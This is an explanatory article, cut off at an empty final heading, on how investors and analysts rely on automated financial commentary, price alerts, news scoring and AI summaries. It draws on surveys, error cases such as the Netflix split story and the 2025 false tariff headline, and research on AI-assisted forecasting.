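# How people rely on, or fail to question, automated market commentary, alerts and trading systems

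## What it means to rely on automated financial information

Automated financial information is software-generated text, warnings and trading instructions about markets that people act on. It includes earnings stories written from templates, phone price alerts, chatbot answers about companies, and orders that programs send to exchanges. Research on how people use it draws on two older fields: human factors, which studies people working with automation in cockpits, cars and control rooms, and the study of how investors process information. Chatbots built on large language models have greatly increased the supply in the past few years, but much simpler programs still produce many alerts and orders.

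Suppose an investor gets a phone alert that a share she owns has fallen 8%, with a line underneath attributing the fall to a weak sales forecast. She has to decide whether to sell, which she can do from the same screen. This is an ordinary situation. Lin, Bumcrot and colleagues (2025), in *Investors in the United States*, found that 46% of American investors with holdings outside retirement accounts trade through a mobile app, as do 80% of those under 35.

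### Outputs and roles

Her message combines two kinds of output. The news of the 8% fall is an alert, which software sends to a person when a condition is met, such as a price moving by more than a set amount. The reason given below it is automated market commentary, which is text about prices, companies or markets that software has written or summarised. She can check the fall against the quoted price in seconds. The reason takes longer to check because it is a claim about cause, and it can be wrong even when the alert is right. For instance, if the company has just paid a large special dividend, the share price drops by roughly the amount of the payment, and she has lost almost nothing.

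Software can also place orders. If she had set up a stop-loss (an instruction to sell once the price falls below a chosen level), the software might have sold the share before she read anything.

A person who relies on automated financial information can be a reader, an approver or a monitor. A reader receives commentary or an alert, and nothing happens until she acts. An approver decides whether a program can go ahead with a sale it has proposed. A monitor watches a program that trades by itself and can stop it. Approvers and monitors are both a "human in the loop", which means a person who must approve, or can stop, what an automated system proposes or does. Professional traders often work with a mixture of these arrangements. Software checks the orders they type and may stop an oversized one with a soft block, which they can override, or a hard block, which they cannot.

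### Trust and reliance

Trust is a person's belief that a system will serve them well. Reliance is acting on the system's output, with or without that belief. An investor who considers her alert service sloppy but follows its sell alert because she has a meeting in two minutes relies on the service without trusting it. Another investor may trust the service but keep the share for tax reasons.

The distinction between trust and reliance comes from work on automation outside finance. *How Can I Trust You?*, a study of automated driving, treats trust as an attitude, a willingness to be vulnerable to what the system does. Reliance is the resulting behaviour, which includes paying less attention to the driving. The behaviour does not follow closely from the attitude, so one questionnaire cannot measure both. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed the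 literature and found that the correlation between the two was quite low on average, so more trusting people do not necessarily depend on automation more. *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation* reports a generally positive link whose strength varies widely, and names workload and risk among the other influences on behaviour. The size of the correlation may well differ for investors, but they too face pressures that make people act differently from what they believe, such as haste and the consequences of being wrong.

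Financial surveys show the same gap. The investor-education foundation of FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulator, polled 1,033 consumers for *The machines are coming (with personal finance information). Do we trust them?* (2024). Only 5% named AI as a source they used in financial decisions. Yet 30% trusted information from AI about how to divide up a portfolio, compared with 37% who trusted it from a financial professional, according to the foundation's release.

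Researchers therefore need to measure reliance through behaviour. In experiments, they often use the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves from their first answer towards the advice, as a share of the gap between the two. In live markets, they can look at what happens when a tool becomes unavailable. Marginal Revolution's *Trading with ChatGPT* (2025) reprints the abstract of a paper that found stock trading volume fell significantly during ChatGPT outages. The drop was larger for firms with news released just before or during the outage, which is consistent with traders using the chatbot to digest the news. The drop doesn't show whether the missing trades would have been good ones, though the paper also finds that AI-assisted trading makes share prices more informative in the long run.

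### When reliance goes wrong

Five terms describe the ways in which reliance and its absence can fail.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overreliance | Acting on output that is wrong when checking or one's own judgement would have done better | The investor sells because of the sales-forecast story, although the company's own announcement would have told her about the dividend. |
| Underreliance | Rejecting output that is right and would have improved the decision | She dismisses a correct warning that her account no longer covers a loan against her shares, and the broker sells them for her. |
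| Automation bias | Using a system's output as a substitute for looking at the evidence | An analyst rates a company from a chatbot's summary of its annual report and never opens the report. |
| Automation complacency | Monitoring a system less closely because it usually works | After months without a fault, a trader stops watching an order-placing program and misses an hour of duplicate orders. |
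| Algorithm aversion | Preferring human judgement to an algorithm that performs at least as well, especially after seeing the algorithm err | A saver leaves an automated portfolio service after one bad quarter for an adviser with a worse record. |

Overreliance and underreliance depend on whether the automated output was right, so diagnosing them requires a standard of correctness. Profit is a poor standard because someone may sell a share for a false reason and still look clever if the price keeps falling. Automation bias describes how a person reached a decision, and that decision can still turn out well if the automated output was accurate. Complacency is harder to judge because constantly watching a dependable program would waste attention that the trader needs elsewhere.

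*Transparent systems, opaque results*, a study of people working with automated aids, describes two opposite effects of task difficulty. People who find a task hard may rely more on the aid, even where they would judge better alone. But the aid also makes more errors on hard cases, and if those errors are conspicuous, as false alerts tend to be, people may trust and use it less. Explaining a price move is hard, and errors in the explanation are rarely conspicuous. On this account, commentary should invite more misplaced reliance than a plain price alert does, though the study did not test this on investors.

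### Omission and commission errors

A commission error happens when someone follows a wrong alert, for example when an investor sells after an alert reports an 8% fall that came from a faulty price feed. An omission error happens when someone does nothing because no alert came. If an investor asks for an alert whenever a share falls 10% in a day, and it falls 6% a day for five days, the share loses more than a quarter of its value, but the software, working exactly as she set it up, sends her nothing.

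Moving the threshold trades one error against the other. A lower threshold catches the slow slide but sends more messages about nothing, which reduces alert precision, the share of alerts that point to a real problem. The two sorts of failure also seem to affect people differently. *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm*, an experiment in which 88 participants carried out a flight task alongside a signalling system, starts from earlier research suggesting that false alarms and misses work through separate processes. False alarms bear on trust in signals, and so on whether people respond to a warning. Misses bear on trust in silence, and so on whether people assume that no warning means no trouble. (Researchers in this tradition call the first behaviour "compliance" and keep "reliance" for the second, a narrower use of the word than the usual one.)

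Omission errors are harder for an investor to notice than commission errors. A mistaken sale is recorded with a time and a price, but she has no record of a sale she never considered and could not report it in a survey. Commentary can also cause omission errors, as when a summary of an annual report leaves out a lawsuit. Monitors are particularly exposed to these errors because their job is largely to notice what the system has not flagged. Approvers see a stream of proposals, so their greater risk is approving a bad one.

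### How common the practice is

Blankespoor, Croom and Grant (2024) surveyed 2,175 retail investors (individuals who invest their own money) for *Generative AI and Investor Processing of Financial Information*. About 47% had used generative AI to process financial information or inform an investment decision. Of those users, 41% did so rarely and 32% weekly or more, so about 15% of the whole sample used it at least weekly. Roughly half the respondents came from Prolific, an online survey panel, and the rest were customers of Public, a brokerage app with its own chatbot. The researchers warn that both groups may be more comfortable with technology than the typical investor.

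One suggested reason why others hold back from using these tools is algorithm aversion, but the survey cannot establish this. Among all respondents, 54% named reliability and accuracy as a limitation of the tools, and avoiding a tool for that reason is algorithm aversion only if the tool performs at least as well as the alternative.

Later figures from regulators vary a good deal. The French markets authority (AMF) surveyed a representative sample of 2,120 adults in autumn 2025, and its *Household Savings Newsletter* (2025) put the share who use AI to look for information before investing at 11%. A further AMF analysis put it at 19% for people under 35 and 4% for those over 55. Only 5% of the AI users relied on it exclusively. Among holders of investment products, 8% said they frequently use AI to guide or change their investments, 33% said occasionally and 59% said never.

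The British regulator's numbers are far higher, for a younger and more interested group. FCA's *Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities* reports a survey of 24 July 2026 among 666 people aged 18 to 40 who owned investments or would consider buying some within a year. Four in five of the less experienced investors had used AI for help with investing. Across the survey, 56% trusted AI tools, compared with 46% for the press, and 38% thought it fine to make an investment decision based solely on AI output. Yet 73% knew that AI can give inaccurate information, and 86% understood the need to check the sources it refers to. If everyone answered both questions, at least 24% of respondents accept the need to check sources and also think it fine to decide on the output alone. Some of them may mean that they would check first. The survey did not observe how many actually check.

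Commercial polls stretch the range further:

- YouGov's *DIY investors* has 14% of Americans who manage their own investments using AI tools to learn about products or strategies.
- IFA Magazine's *One in four UK retail investors now use AI* reports 23% from a study by the fund manager Fidelity International, with 1,000 British respondents.
- EY's *Nearly half of global consumers now use AI to guide savings* (2026) gives 49% for savings and investment decisions over six months, among more than 18,000 people in 23 countries.
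- The website Investing.com found 62% among 938 American investors, in a release titled *Nearly Two-Thirds Of Retail Investors Now Use AI To Inform Investment Decisions* (2026).

Much of the spread probably comes from differences in the questions and the samples. Far more people will say yes to "Have you ever used AI to assist with a decision" than to "is AI one of your sources", and online investors differ from the general public. The French figure deserves the most weight for a whole population, though it is a year old and the AMF expects use to rise sharply. Among people who already invest, a fair estimate is that between a fifth and a half have used AI, and that far fewer regularly use it to guide decisions. All these surveys cover only AI tools, not template-written earnings stories or ordinary price alerts, so they understate investors' exposure to automated information as a whole.

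AI use is more uneven inside financial firms. *AI adoption and trends in securities markets* (2026), from the EU's securities regulator, ESMA, finds that larger firms have already adopted AI, while smaller ones are adopting it more slowly. Finance Magnates' *Finance Firms Keep 87% of AI Use Cases Internal* reports from the same regulator's survey that 74% of responding firms let employees use public generative AI tools and 32% have a formal policy. These percentages cover only the firms that replied, so they may not represent the whole industry.

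Most of what these surveys report about AI placing orders for consumers concerns what people intend to do. A review published by the FCA estimates that a fifth of people, or 11 million British adults, are likely to use AI that acts autonomously within goals they set. Their role would then change from reading financial information to monitoring what the AI does.

### What investors ask chatbots

Records of the questions people actually asked are better evidence than their recollections, and two large sets exist. Blankespoor and colleagues obtained a random sample of 40,381 questions that customers of Public had put to its chatbot, Alpha, in mid-2024. They removed requests for app support, incoherent entries and 2,999 requests for explicit advice, which Alpha does not answer, then used a machine classifier to sort the remaining 29,242. Requests to explain or interpret something made up 47.5%,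 searches for shares that meet some criterion 27.8%, and requests for summaries 4.6%. Nearly three-quarters of the questions concerned market data, typically how a share was performing or why its price had moved. The typical question is therefore close to the second line of the investor's phone alert. These percentages are approximate, because the classifier agreed with human coders only about three-quarters of the time and Alpha offers ready-made questions that customers can tap.

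The larger set comes from one of China's biggest generative AI platforms. *How Stock Market Participants Use Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Ecker, Li and colleagues, 2026) analyses 1.7 million stock-related queries from the first half of 2024. HEC Paris' *Interpreting the Stock Market Depends on How Well You Interact*, by two of the researchers, reports that 77.6% of queries involved putting information together, for example to explain why something happened, judge its impact or compare firms, while 3.3% asked for a summary. A query could count under several headings, so these figures can't be compared directly with the Alpha percentages. Still, people in both sets mainly asked for interpretation and rarely for summaries of long documents, which many had expected to be the main use.

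In the Prolific half of the American survey, 27.4% of AI users had asked AI for a recommendation on a financial decision, and less sophisticated investors were more likely to have done so. When Blankespoor and colleagues tried such requests themselves, the tools often directed them to analysts' price targets and recommendations. An investor who asks a chatbot whether to sell may therefore be relying indirectly on a human analyst.

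Most users ask few questions. CUHK Business School's *How retail investors use GenAI to navigate stock markets*, another account of the Chinese study, reports that 40% of users asked the platform only one stock question and 8.5% asked more than 20. Queries peak during trading hours and rise around company announcements, largely in step with media coverage, which suggests that users hear the news elsewhere and then ask what it means. Users who kept asking picked up vocabulary from earlier answers. For example, after an answer mentioned return on equity, a later query was more likely to mention it too.

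Users were also less likely to continue after answers that were long or full of references. Readers need references to check an answer, and 86% of the young investors in the FCA's survey said they understood the need to do so. The comparison is loose because the two groups live in different countries and answered in different years, but the Chinese users' behaviour gives some reason to doubt that people who understand the need to check answers do much checking.

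## How automated commentary and alerts are made, and how errors pass through them

Several kinds of software produce market commentary and alerts. Chatbots explain price moves, while older programs fill in sentence templates with company results, score news articles for trading programs, or send a message when a price crosses a set level. These programs work from different inputs and tend to make different mistakes. The mistakes spread because one program's output is often another's input, and people copy from both.

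### Template earnings stories

An automated earnings story starts from a data feed that contains a company's latest results, its results a year earlier and the average of analysts' forecasts. Editors write sentences in advance, with gaps for the numbers, and set rules for which sentences to use. If a company earned $1.10 a share and analysts expected $1.00, the program picks a sentence about beating expectations and inserts both figures. It can publish the story within seconds of the data arriving. The Associated Press, a large American news agency, began producing earnings stories this way in 2014.

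The program doesn't interpret text, so it can't misread it. It typically goes wrong by using a correct number in a situation the template's author did not foresee. In July 2015, an automated Associated Press story reported that Netflix shares had fallen 71% since the start of the year, when they had roughly doubled in value. The company had just replaced each share with seven new ones, and the program compared the price of a new share with the January price of an old one. Because the value had doubled, a new share was worth about two-sevenths, or 29%, of that earlier price, which looked like a 71% fall.

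This kind of error recurs whenever a company splits its shares, until someone changes the rule. An editor checking a price chart would have noticed it at once, but much of the saving from automation comes from publishing without an editor's review.

### News analytics

News analytics software turns articles into numbers that trading programs can act on. *First to "Read" the News* (von Beschwitz, Keim and Massa, 2015) studied RavenPack, a major vendor that scored every article on the Dow Jones newswire. Its software identified the companies mentioned in an article and gave each a relevance score from 0 to 100. In an article about an acquisition, the buyer scored 100 and a bank that advised on the deal scored around 20. The software also scored tone, from 0 for bad news to 100 for good news. Subscribers received the scores about 300 milliseconds after the article appeared. A trading program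 might then buy whenever relevance was at least 90, the cut-off RavenPack recommended, and tone was above 50.

The typical error is linking an article to the wrong company or overstating the company's role in it. Programs trade on the article's score before anyone has time to read the article.

It is hard to tell whether such mistakes move prices, because a price change after an article may be a response to the article itself. To separate the two effects, the researchers used improved versions of RavenPack's software, which the company released in 2011 and 2012 and used to re-score articles back to 2004. They picked out articles that the old software had marked as highly relevant to a company but the newest version had not. They compared these with articles that had the same error from before April 2009, when the fast service did not yet exist and nobody could trade on its scores.

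Once the service was running, share prices moved about half a basis point (half a cent on a $100 share) further in the direction of the mistaken score during the first five seconds. Prices began to reverse after about 30 seconds, and most of the initial reaction had gone within two minutes. Von Beschwitz and colleagues suggest that human traders had by then read the article and traded against the error. The timing fits that explanation, but they did not observe who was trading. The estimated reversal is about as large as the initial move but is not statistically significant.

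The 2015 draft compares the pattern to a miniature flash crash, a sudden price collapse that quickly reverses. In the published version, von Beschwitz, Keim and Massa (2020) call the distortions small, which fits the numbers better. However, the average is a poor measure of rare disasters because the researchers capped returns at 2% in either direction. It also covers only one vendor, so the effect of all automated news reading is probably larger.

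RavenPack's old software also made the opposite mistake. It missed or underrated 7,342 (2.3%) of 321,912 pairings of an article with a company to which it was highly relevant. Share prices still reacted to the news, but slightly later. When the software scored a relevant article correctly, the first five seconds accounted for 1.3 percentage points more of the two-minute price reaction, against an average of about 13%. The error therefore deprived subscribers of a few seconds' advantage and did other investors little harm.

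Trading firms also seem to have adjusted how much they relied on RavenPack based on its record. Prices followed its new tone scores more strongly in industries where its scores had predicted price reactions well over the previous months. An improvement of one standard deviation in that record almost doubled the effect. The trading programs may have learned to make this adjustment themselves, or people may have updated them by hand.

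### Summaries and explanations from language models

To summarize a text such as a news article, an annual report or the transcript of a call with investors, software finds the relevant passages and sends them to a language model with an instruction, for example to write three bullet points. The model generates the summary a fragment at a time, predicting each fragment from the passages, the instruction and patterns it learned in training. The typical error is a fluent statement that the source does not support. For example, the model may attach a date from one part of an article to an event from another.

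To explain why a share price is moving, the software also searches for news about the company from around the same time and prompts the model to connect the news to the move. Timing alone is weak evidence of cause, because the share may have started to fall before the story appeared, or every company in the industry may have fallen with it. Unless the designers supply those facts too, the model has little basis for telling a cause from a coincidence.

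Professionals' research platforms now include such tools. *Generative AI for Analysts* (Xue, Zhang and Zhu, 2026) describes how the main data vendors introduced them. In December 2023, FactSet announced Mercury, which answers questions in ordinary language, draws charts and prepares presentations from FactSet's own data. Capital IQ followed with Chat IQ in November 2024 and Bloomberg with Document Insights in April 2025.

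The best documented errors are from Bloomberg's news service, which began placing AI-generated bullet-point summaries at the top of its articles in January 2025. By late March it had corrected at least three dozen of them, according to a New York Times report quoted in *Bloomberg has a rocky start with AI summaries* (Roush, 2025). One article correctly reported that President Trump would announce car tariffs as soon as that day, but its summary gave the wrong timing for a broader set of tariffs. Other summaries gave wrong figures or attributed statements to the wrong source.

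Readers could have caught the tariff error by reading the article under the summary, but few had much reason to, since Bloomberg offered the summaries partly to save readers time. The Washington Times (2025) found at least 20 stories from which Bloomberg had removed the summary after publication.

Bloomberg's journalists were better placed than its readers to catch the errors. The company said that journalists had "full control" over the summaries, but *Bloomberg and the Bots* (Darcy, 2025) reports that staff said they could not stop the software from publishing errors. Both statements could be true if journalists can remove a summary only after it is online. In that case, the first readers see whatever the model wrote, without a journalist having approved it.

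The number of corrections does not give an error rate, because it leaves out the summaries that were right and the errors that nobody noticed.

People can spread a model's error by mistaking its summary for a direct quotation. Tobitt (2026), in *AI journalism mistakes*, describes how the New York Times printed an AI-generated summary of the views of Pierre Poilievre, the Canadian opposition leader, as a quotation, though he had never used those words. The story was not financial, but the same mistake with a central banker's remarks could matter a great deal, since traders study the exact wording.

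### Threshold alerts

A threshold alert needs a live number, a reference number and a rule. Suppose an investor asks for a message when a share moves 5% from the previous day's close of $50. The software compares each new price with $47.50 and $52.50 and sends a message when the price reaches either. Brokers' software checks orders similarly, by comparing the size of each order with a limit the firm has chosen.

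The arithmetic is rarely wrong, so errors usually come from the data or the settings. A single faulty price report of $5 would set off the investor's alert. So would a two-for-one share split if the software kept using the old $50 close. A price that hovers around $47.50 can trigger a message every few minutes unless the designers add a pause or require the price to recover before the alert can fire again. If the investor opens a message after twenty minutes, the price in it may no longer be available.

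When a firm connects its alerts to its commentary, a false alert can produce a false explanation. In the example, the software might respond to the faulty $5 report by prompting a language model to explain the 90% fall. Because the prompt presents the fall as fact and a search will usually find some news about the company, the model may well produce a plausible reason. The investor then has two messages that seem to confirm each other but come from the same wrong price. To prevent this, the software would have to check the price against a second feed before requesting an explanation.

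### Comparing the faults

Most errors in automated commentary belong to one of four classes, which differ in how easily a reader can catch them.

| Fault | Real example | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Stale item | A 2002 story about United Airlines' bankruptcy that investors took for news in 2008 | The original publication date |
| Wrong company | The articles that RavenPack's early software wrongly marked as highly relevant to a company | The article itself |
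| Wrong number | The 71% fall in Netflix shares; the wrong tariff date in Bloomberg's summary | A price chart; the article under the summary |
| Cause asserted without evidence | A plunge in oil prices in March 2026, which press coverage tied to a false post although prices were already falling | The timing of the price move, and what else happened that day |

Anyone who opens the right document can usually check for the first three faults in a minute or two. A false cause is harder to refute, because nobody publishes the true cause of a price move. Publishers probably correct few false causes for the same reason, so lists of corrections are likely to understate this fault more than the others. The example in the table comes from human journalists, who face the same difficulty as the software.

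### How false headlines reached prices

On 8 September 2008, investors came across an old Chicago Tribune story about United Airlines' bankruptcy filing of December 2002. It was on the website of the Sun-Sentinel, a Florida newspaper with the same owner, where a list of popular stories had linked to it. Google's news software found the page, which did not show the original date, and presented the story as new. Only software had passed the story on until an employee of a small research firm found it in a search and put a summary on Bloomberg's terminals, which many professional traders use. Shares in the airline's parent company fell from about $12 to about $3 within minutes, before the Nasdaq exchange halted trading. They closed at around $11.

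The research firm's employee had the best chance to stop the error. The text described events from 2002, and a call to the airline would have confirmed that the story was old. Traders could have looked for an announcement from the airline, but the price was falling, and anyone who stopped to check risked selling at a much lower price if the story proved true.

Shortly after 1 p.m. in New York on 23 April 2013, hackers who had taken over the Associated Press's Twitter account posted falsely that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. American shares briefly lost more than $100 billion in value, according to Hilotin's *When fake news meets oil markets*, and prices recovered within minutes of the denials. Reporters at the White House could see that nothing had happened, but most traders could not, and they would normally have taken the Associated Press's name on the account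 as good evidence. Von Beschwitz and colleagues note that some commentators blamed trading programs for the fall and others blamed human traders. Nobody can tell which was responsible from the price chart alone.

The false report of a tariff pause in April 2025 is much better documented. At about 8:30 a.m. on 7 April, a Fox News interviewer asked Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, whether President Trump would consider a 90-day pause in his new tariffs. Hassett answered, in effect, that the president would decide. CNN's *How Actual ‘Fake News’ on X Caused Real Market Whiplash Monday Morning* (2025) describes what happened next.

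| New York time | What happened | Person or program | Possible check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:11 | Hammer Capital, an X account with about 1,000 followers, posts that Trump is considering a pause for every country except China. | Apparently a person | The recording of the interview |
| 10:13 | Walter Bloomberg, an account with over 800,000 followers and no link to Bloomberg News, copies the headline. | Apparently a person | The recording, or the news agencies' own headlines |
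| 10:15 | An anchor on the business channel CNBC reads the headline out. A banner shows it less than a minute later. | People | Hassett or the White House |
| 10:19 | The news agency Reuters sends an alert that cites CNBC. | Probably a journalist | Hassett or the White House |
| 12:28 | Reuters withdraws the alert. | Probably a journalist | |

Axios' *Markets lurch on false Trump tariff pause report* (2025) attributes the headline to one person's apparent misinterpretation of Hassett's remark, so a program need not have misread anything. Software still helped spread the headline. According to NPR (2025), both accounts had blue badges, which X sells and which increase the reach of a user's posts, and dozens of other accounts with badges shared the headline. Trading programs may also have bought shares on it, but no published account shows how much of the buying was theirs.

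The S&P 500, the main American share index, gained $2.4 trillion between 10:08 and 10:18, according to Dow Jones Market Data figures cited by NPR. The timing complicates the usual account, because the rise began three minutes before the earliest post that CNN found. Hammer Capital later claimed that trading desks had been circulating the headline from 10:09, and CNN notes that shares were already recovering from their low that morning. The rise was over by the time Reuters sent its alert, so the alert can't have caused it, although it may have kept some people believing the headline for longer.

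Counting sources would have misled anyone trying to verify the headline, because the four apparent sources were probably all repeating one misreading. The person behind Walter Bloomberg said he had got it from Reuters. Hammer Capital pointed to Reuters and CNBC, Reuters cited CNBC, and CNBC would not tell NPR where it had found the headline.

CNBC's handling of the headline also shows how a caveat can disappear. On air, one presenter said they were still trying to find the source, and according to PolitiFact, CNBC's reporters repeatedly said that the White House had not confirmed the news. The banner on the screen carried no such warning, so someone watching with the sound off would have seen the news stated as fact. CNBC's Washington correspondent corrected the report within about 20 minutes.

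The index had risen from 4.7% below the previous close to 3.4% above it. Fortune (2025) puts the rise at over 7%, probably from a different starting point. Wealth Professional's *Fake headline sends Wall Street into US$2.4 trillion whiplash* reports that after the White House denied the story, the index lost $2.5 trillion by 10:41. It ended the day down 0.2%, but people who bought near the top still lost money. Some readers may also have kept believing the story after prices corrected, since The Irish Times' *Fake news* (2026) suggests that investors may go on acting on a story they know is false.

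On 10 March 2026, a false item came from the US government itself. Traders feared a long closure of the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the world's oil passes, during a war with Iran. A post on the X account of the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, said the Navy had escorted an oil tanker through the strait. The post disappeared within minutes, and the White House confirmed that no escort had taken place. A spokesperson told the news agency AFP that Energy Department staff had put the wrong caption on a video clip (AFP report in Al-Monitor, 2026).

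The price of American crude oil fell by as much as 19%, and a fund that tracks oil prices lost $84 million of its market value in ten minutes, according to Fortune (2026). The post can't account for the whole 19%, because oil prices were already falling when it appeared. Bloomberg's *US Didn’t Escort Tanker Through Hormuz, Refuting Wright Post* (2026) says they "extended declines" after it. At 1:40 p.m. the price was still 14% below the previous day's, according to Argus Media's *Hormuz escort claim pushes oil futures lower* (2026). The fund's ten-minute loss is a better guide to the post's effect, although other news could have arrived in those minutes.

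Careful checking would have helped less here than in the tariff case, where a trader could have gone back to Hassett's interview and found that he never said what the headline claimed. Tracing the tanker report to its origin would have led to a cabinet member's own account, which most people would accept as confirmation. Only an independent source, such as the Navy or ship-tracking data, could have exposed the error. The Energy Department did not immediately answer Argus Media's request for comment. Bloomberg's *Wright Says He Takes ‘Full Ownership’ for Erroneous Tanker Post* (2026) reports that Wright later blamed a miscommunication in his department and promised to review its posts himself. His review adds a human check before publication, when checking takes the least effort.

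The price swings in these cases were far larger than the half a basis point that von Beschwitz and colleagues measured. People remember the false headlines that moved markets and forget the many that did not, so the comparison is partly unfair. Still, a misjudged relevance score affects one company for a couple of minutes, and anyone can still read the article, whereas a false headline about war or tariffs affects every investor at once and can't be corrected until someone with the authority to deny it does so.

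### From reading documents to judging output

A language model's forecast is harder to check than a headline, which can be compared with an interview or a company announcement. The forecast has no such source, and the outcome may be a year away. The user has to judge whether the model has reasoned well, which is a different skill from reading the company's results.

*The Promise and Peril of Generative AI* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested how well a model does an analyst's job when the user is not an expert. The researchers gave GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, earnings releases, balance sheets and income statements from 1,000 randomly chosen American companies. They asked it in plain language to pick the three most informative sentences and the three most relevant financial measures, forecast earnings per share a year ahead, and state its confidence. They then compared its 7,114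 forecasts with those of human analysts.

The model selected sentences in much the same way for every company, tending to select those that came early in the release, were easy to read, looked ahead or had a negative tone. Its forecasts were more accurate when it selected readable and forward-looking sentences, but less accurate when it selected negative ones. Its choice of financial measures varied more between companies. When this choice was one standard deviation closer to the measures that human analysts emphasise, its forecast errors were 16.8% smaller. Its forecasts were nearly as accurate as the analysts' only when it selected similar measures.

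The model's stated confidence was only partly useful. It was higher when the model's reasoning looked better, but it did not systematically fall when forecasts became less accurate for releases issued after the training data ended in April 2023. An investor who used the confidence score to decide when to check the forecasts would have had no warning of this decline. Some of the accuracy on earlier releases may not have come from forecasting ability, because the training data could have contained hints of what happened after them.

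Li and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty for investors may shift from processing information to assessing a model's analysis of it. They propose a reliability score that adds up signs of good analysis, such as readable source sentences, measures that analysts would also choose and high stated confidence. Forecasts with higher scores were more accurate. To work out the score, however, a person has to know which measures analysts would choose, and the inexperienced investors who most need help are the least likely to know. The main results held when the researchers repeated the test with the later model GPT-4o and with more expert instructions, but they may not hold for the much stronger models of 2026.

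Professional analysts have the knowledge that inexperienced investors lack, but they too can end up with more output than they can assess. Xue and colleagues studied analysts' reports from before and after FactSet added Mercury to its platform at no extra charge. Using 46,853 pairings of a report with a company from January 2022 to October 2024, they compared the changes in reports that cited FactSet with the changes in those that didn't. Reports that cited FactSet came to use 26% more distinct sources, cover 24% more topics and apply 21% more methods of analysis. They were also more likely to appear within three days of a company's earnings announcement.

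Forecasts in these reports nevertheless became less accurate on average, relative to other analysts' forecasts. The decline was concentrated among analysts with heavy workloads, who covered more complex sets of companies, worked in smaller teams or revised several forecasts on the same day. Analysts with lighter workloads showed little or no decline. The richer reports also contained more conflicting signals, with both good and bad news about the same company, and analysts had to decide how much weight to give each.

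To test whether the information itself had got worse, the researchers trained a conventional statistical program to forecast earnings from the signals in the reports, company accounts and recent forecasts. Its accuracy did not fall for the FactSet reports after the launch, even where busy analysts did worse. Poor information is therefore an unlikely explanation, and the result suggests that the analysts couldn't properly weigh everything they now had.

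The study's main weakness is that it records which reports cite FactSet, not which analysts used Mercury. Some analysts could have cited FactSet only for an ordinary table, while others could have used ChatGPT without ever citing FactSet. The researchers expect this misclassification to make the measured effects too small. The group of FactSet users also changed as the share of reports citing the platform rose from about 25% to nearly 50%. Analysts at smaller brokers were among those who increased their use most. Statistical controls for the analyst, broker and company partly correct for this. Reports that cited Bloomberg, Refinitiv or Capital IQ showed no similar change, which makes an industry-wide trend less likely.

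Li and colleagues inferred the difficulty of judging a model's output from variation in its quality, and Xue and colleagues inferred it from the errors of busy analysts. Neither team observed anyone checking the output. The FactSet result is more direct evidence because it comes from real forecasts by people whose reputations depend on them. Investors also traded less than usual in response to the richer reports, possibly because they too found the mixed signals hard to weigh.

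## What automated commentary does to readers' beliefs and trades

Commentary affects a trade only if a reader notices it, draws a conclusion about the company from it, and decides to act. Researchers can rarely observe what readers conclude. In live markets they mostly measure trading volume (the number of shares that change hands) and how far the price moves. Both can increase because readers understand the news better, because more people have seen it, or because a misleading text has excited them. Experiments help distinguish between these explanations.

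### Template stories and attention

The Associated Press introduced its template-written earnings stories for some companies earlier than for others. In *Capital market effects of media synthesis and dissemination* (2018), Blankespoor, deHaan and Zhu compared companies that already had the stories with companies that did not yet have them. The automated stories increased trading volume and made the shares more liquid, meaning that people could trade them more cheaply and with less effect on the price. The researchers thought individual investors were the most likely source of the extra trades.

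The stories gave readers no new facts, because the figures were already public. But many of the companies had previously received little or no press coverage, so for some readers the story was probably the first sign that results were out. The most natural explanation is therefore that the stories drew attention to the results.

### AI summaries in the Wall Street Journal

A language model's summary can change what readers take away from an article by picking out some of its facts, even though it adds none. Cho, Huang, Pacelli and Rennekamp studied this in *Generative AI and Investor Processing of Financial Media*, a Harvard Business School working paper, using the Wall Street Journal's introduction of a box of AI-generated key points above some of its articles. LeCompte (2026), in *Effects of AI-generated Financial News Summaries*, describes the sample as 1,734 articles about 158 companies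 from July 2024 to June 2025. About a third had a summary.

Ethier (2026), in *New Harvard Business School Research Takes Aim At Some Of AI's Biggest Assumptions*, reports that trading volume was higher and the market reacted more strongly after articles with a summary. Ethier does not give the size of either effect.

The market result is convincing only if the two groups of articles were alike to begin with. If editors tended to put summaries on bigger stories, those stories would have led to more trading anyway. Researchers could check whether the companies were already trading more heavily in the hours before publication, or compare only articles about similar events, such as quarterly results. Neither check is perfect, since an editor may recognise an important story before the market does. The cleanest test would be for the newspaper to choose at random which articles get a summary.

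Many readers may not have known that software wrote the key points. When the newspaper was testing the feature, Futurism reported that the notice about AI appeared only after a reader clicked an information icon in the corner of the box. The higher volume may therefore reflect how people respond to summaries more than their trust in AI.

The same researchers also ran an experiment in which graduate business students read articles randomly assigned to appear with or without a summary, so bigger stories could not explain the differences. The results suggest that summaries improved comprehension and recall of the full article, despite the common fear that they encourage skimming. The summaries also directed readers' attention to the highlighted points, which is why the researchers call them "interpretive cues." However, the students had been asked to read the articles. Someone looking at a phone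 between meetings may read only the summary, and the experiment can't show how often that happens.

Understanding an article better does not guarantee a better trade. A reader may correctly learn that a company had an excellent quarter, but if the share price has already risen to reflect the news, buying now may earn her nothing extra. ECONtribute's *Good news, false expectations?* (2026) describes research in which both retail investors and financial professionals often judged potential returns differently from what standard financial models predict, because they had different ideas about how company news affects shares, which even a perfect summary of the news would not change.

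Huang, Wang and Chen (2025) assessed the quality of trades in a very small study, *Decision-Oriented Text Evaluation*. Three experienced investors read morning market briefs and chose shares they were confident would rise or fall by the close. Some briefs were transcripts from financial news channels and others came from OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o. The investors were right 34% to 40% of the time with the transcripts and 40% to 49% with the AI briefs. They also traded less with the AI briefs, and sales fell most, from an average of 1.36 to 0.56 or 0.96, depending on how the researchers had selected the news for the model.

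One possible reason, the researchers suggest, is that the model's texts leaned towards good news. With three participants, one person's habits could produce the whole pattern. The study also compared spoken television commentary with tidy written text, so brevity may matter more than who or what wrote the brief. The investors did not consistently beat chance with either kind of brief.

### AI-written articles on investor websites

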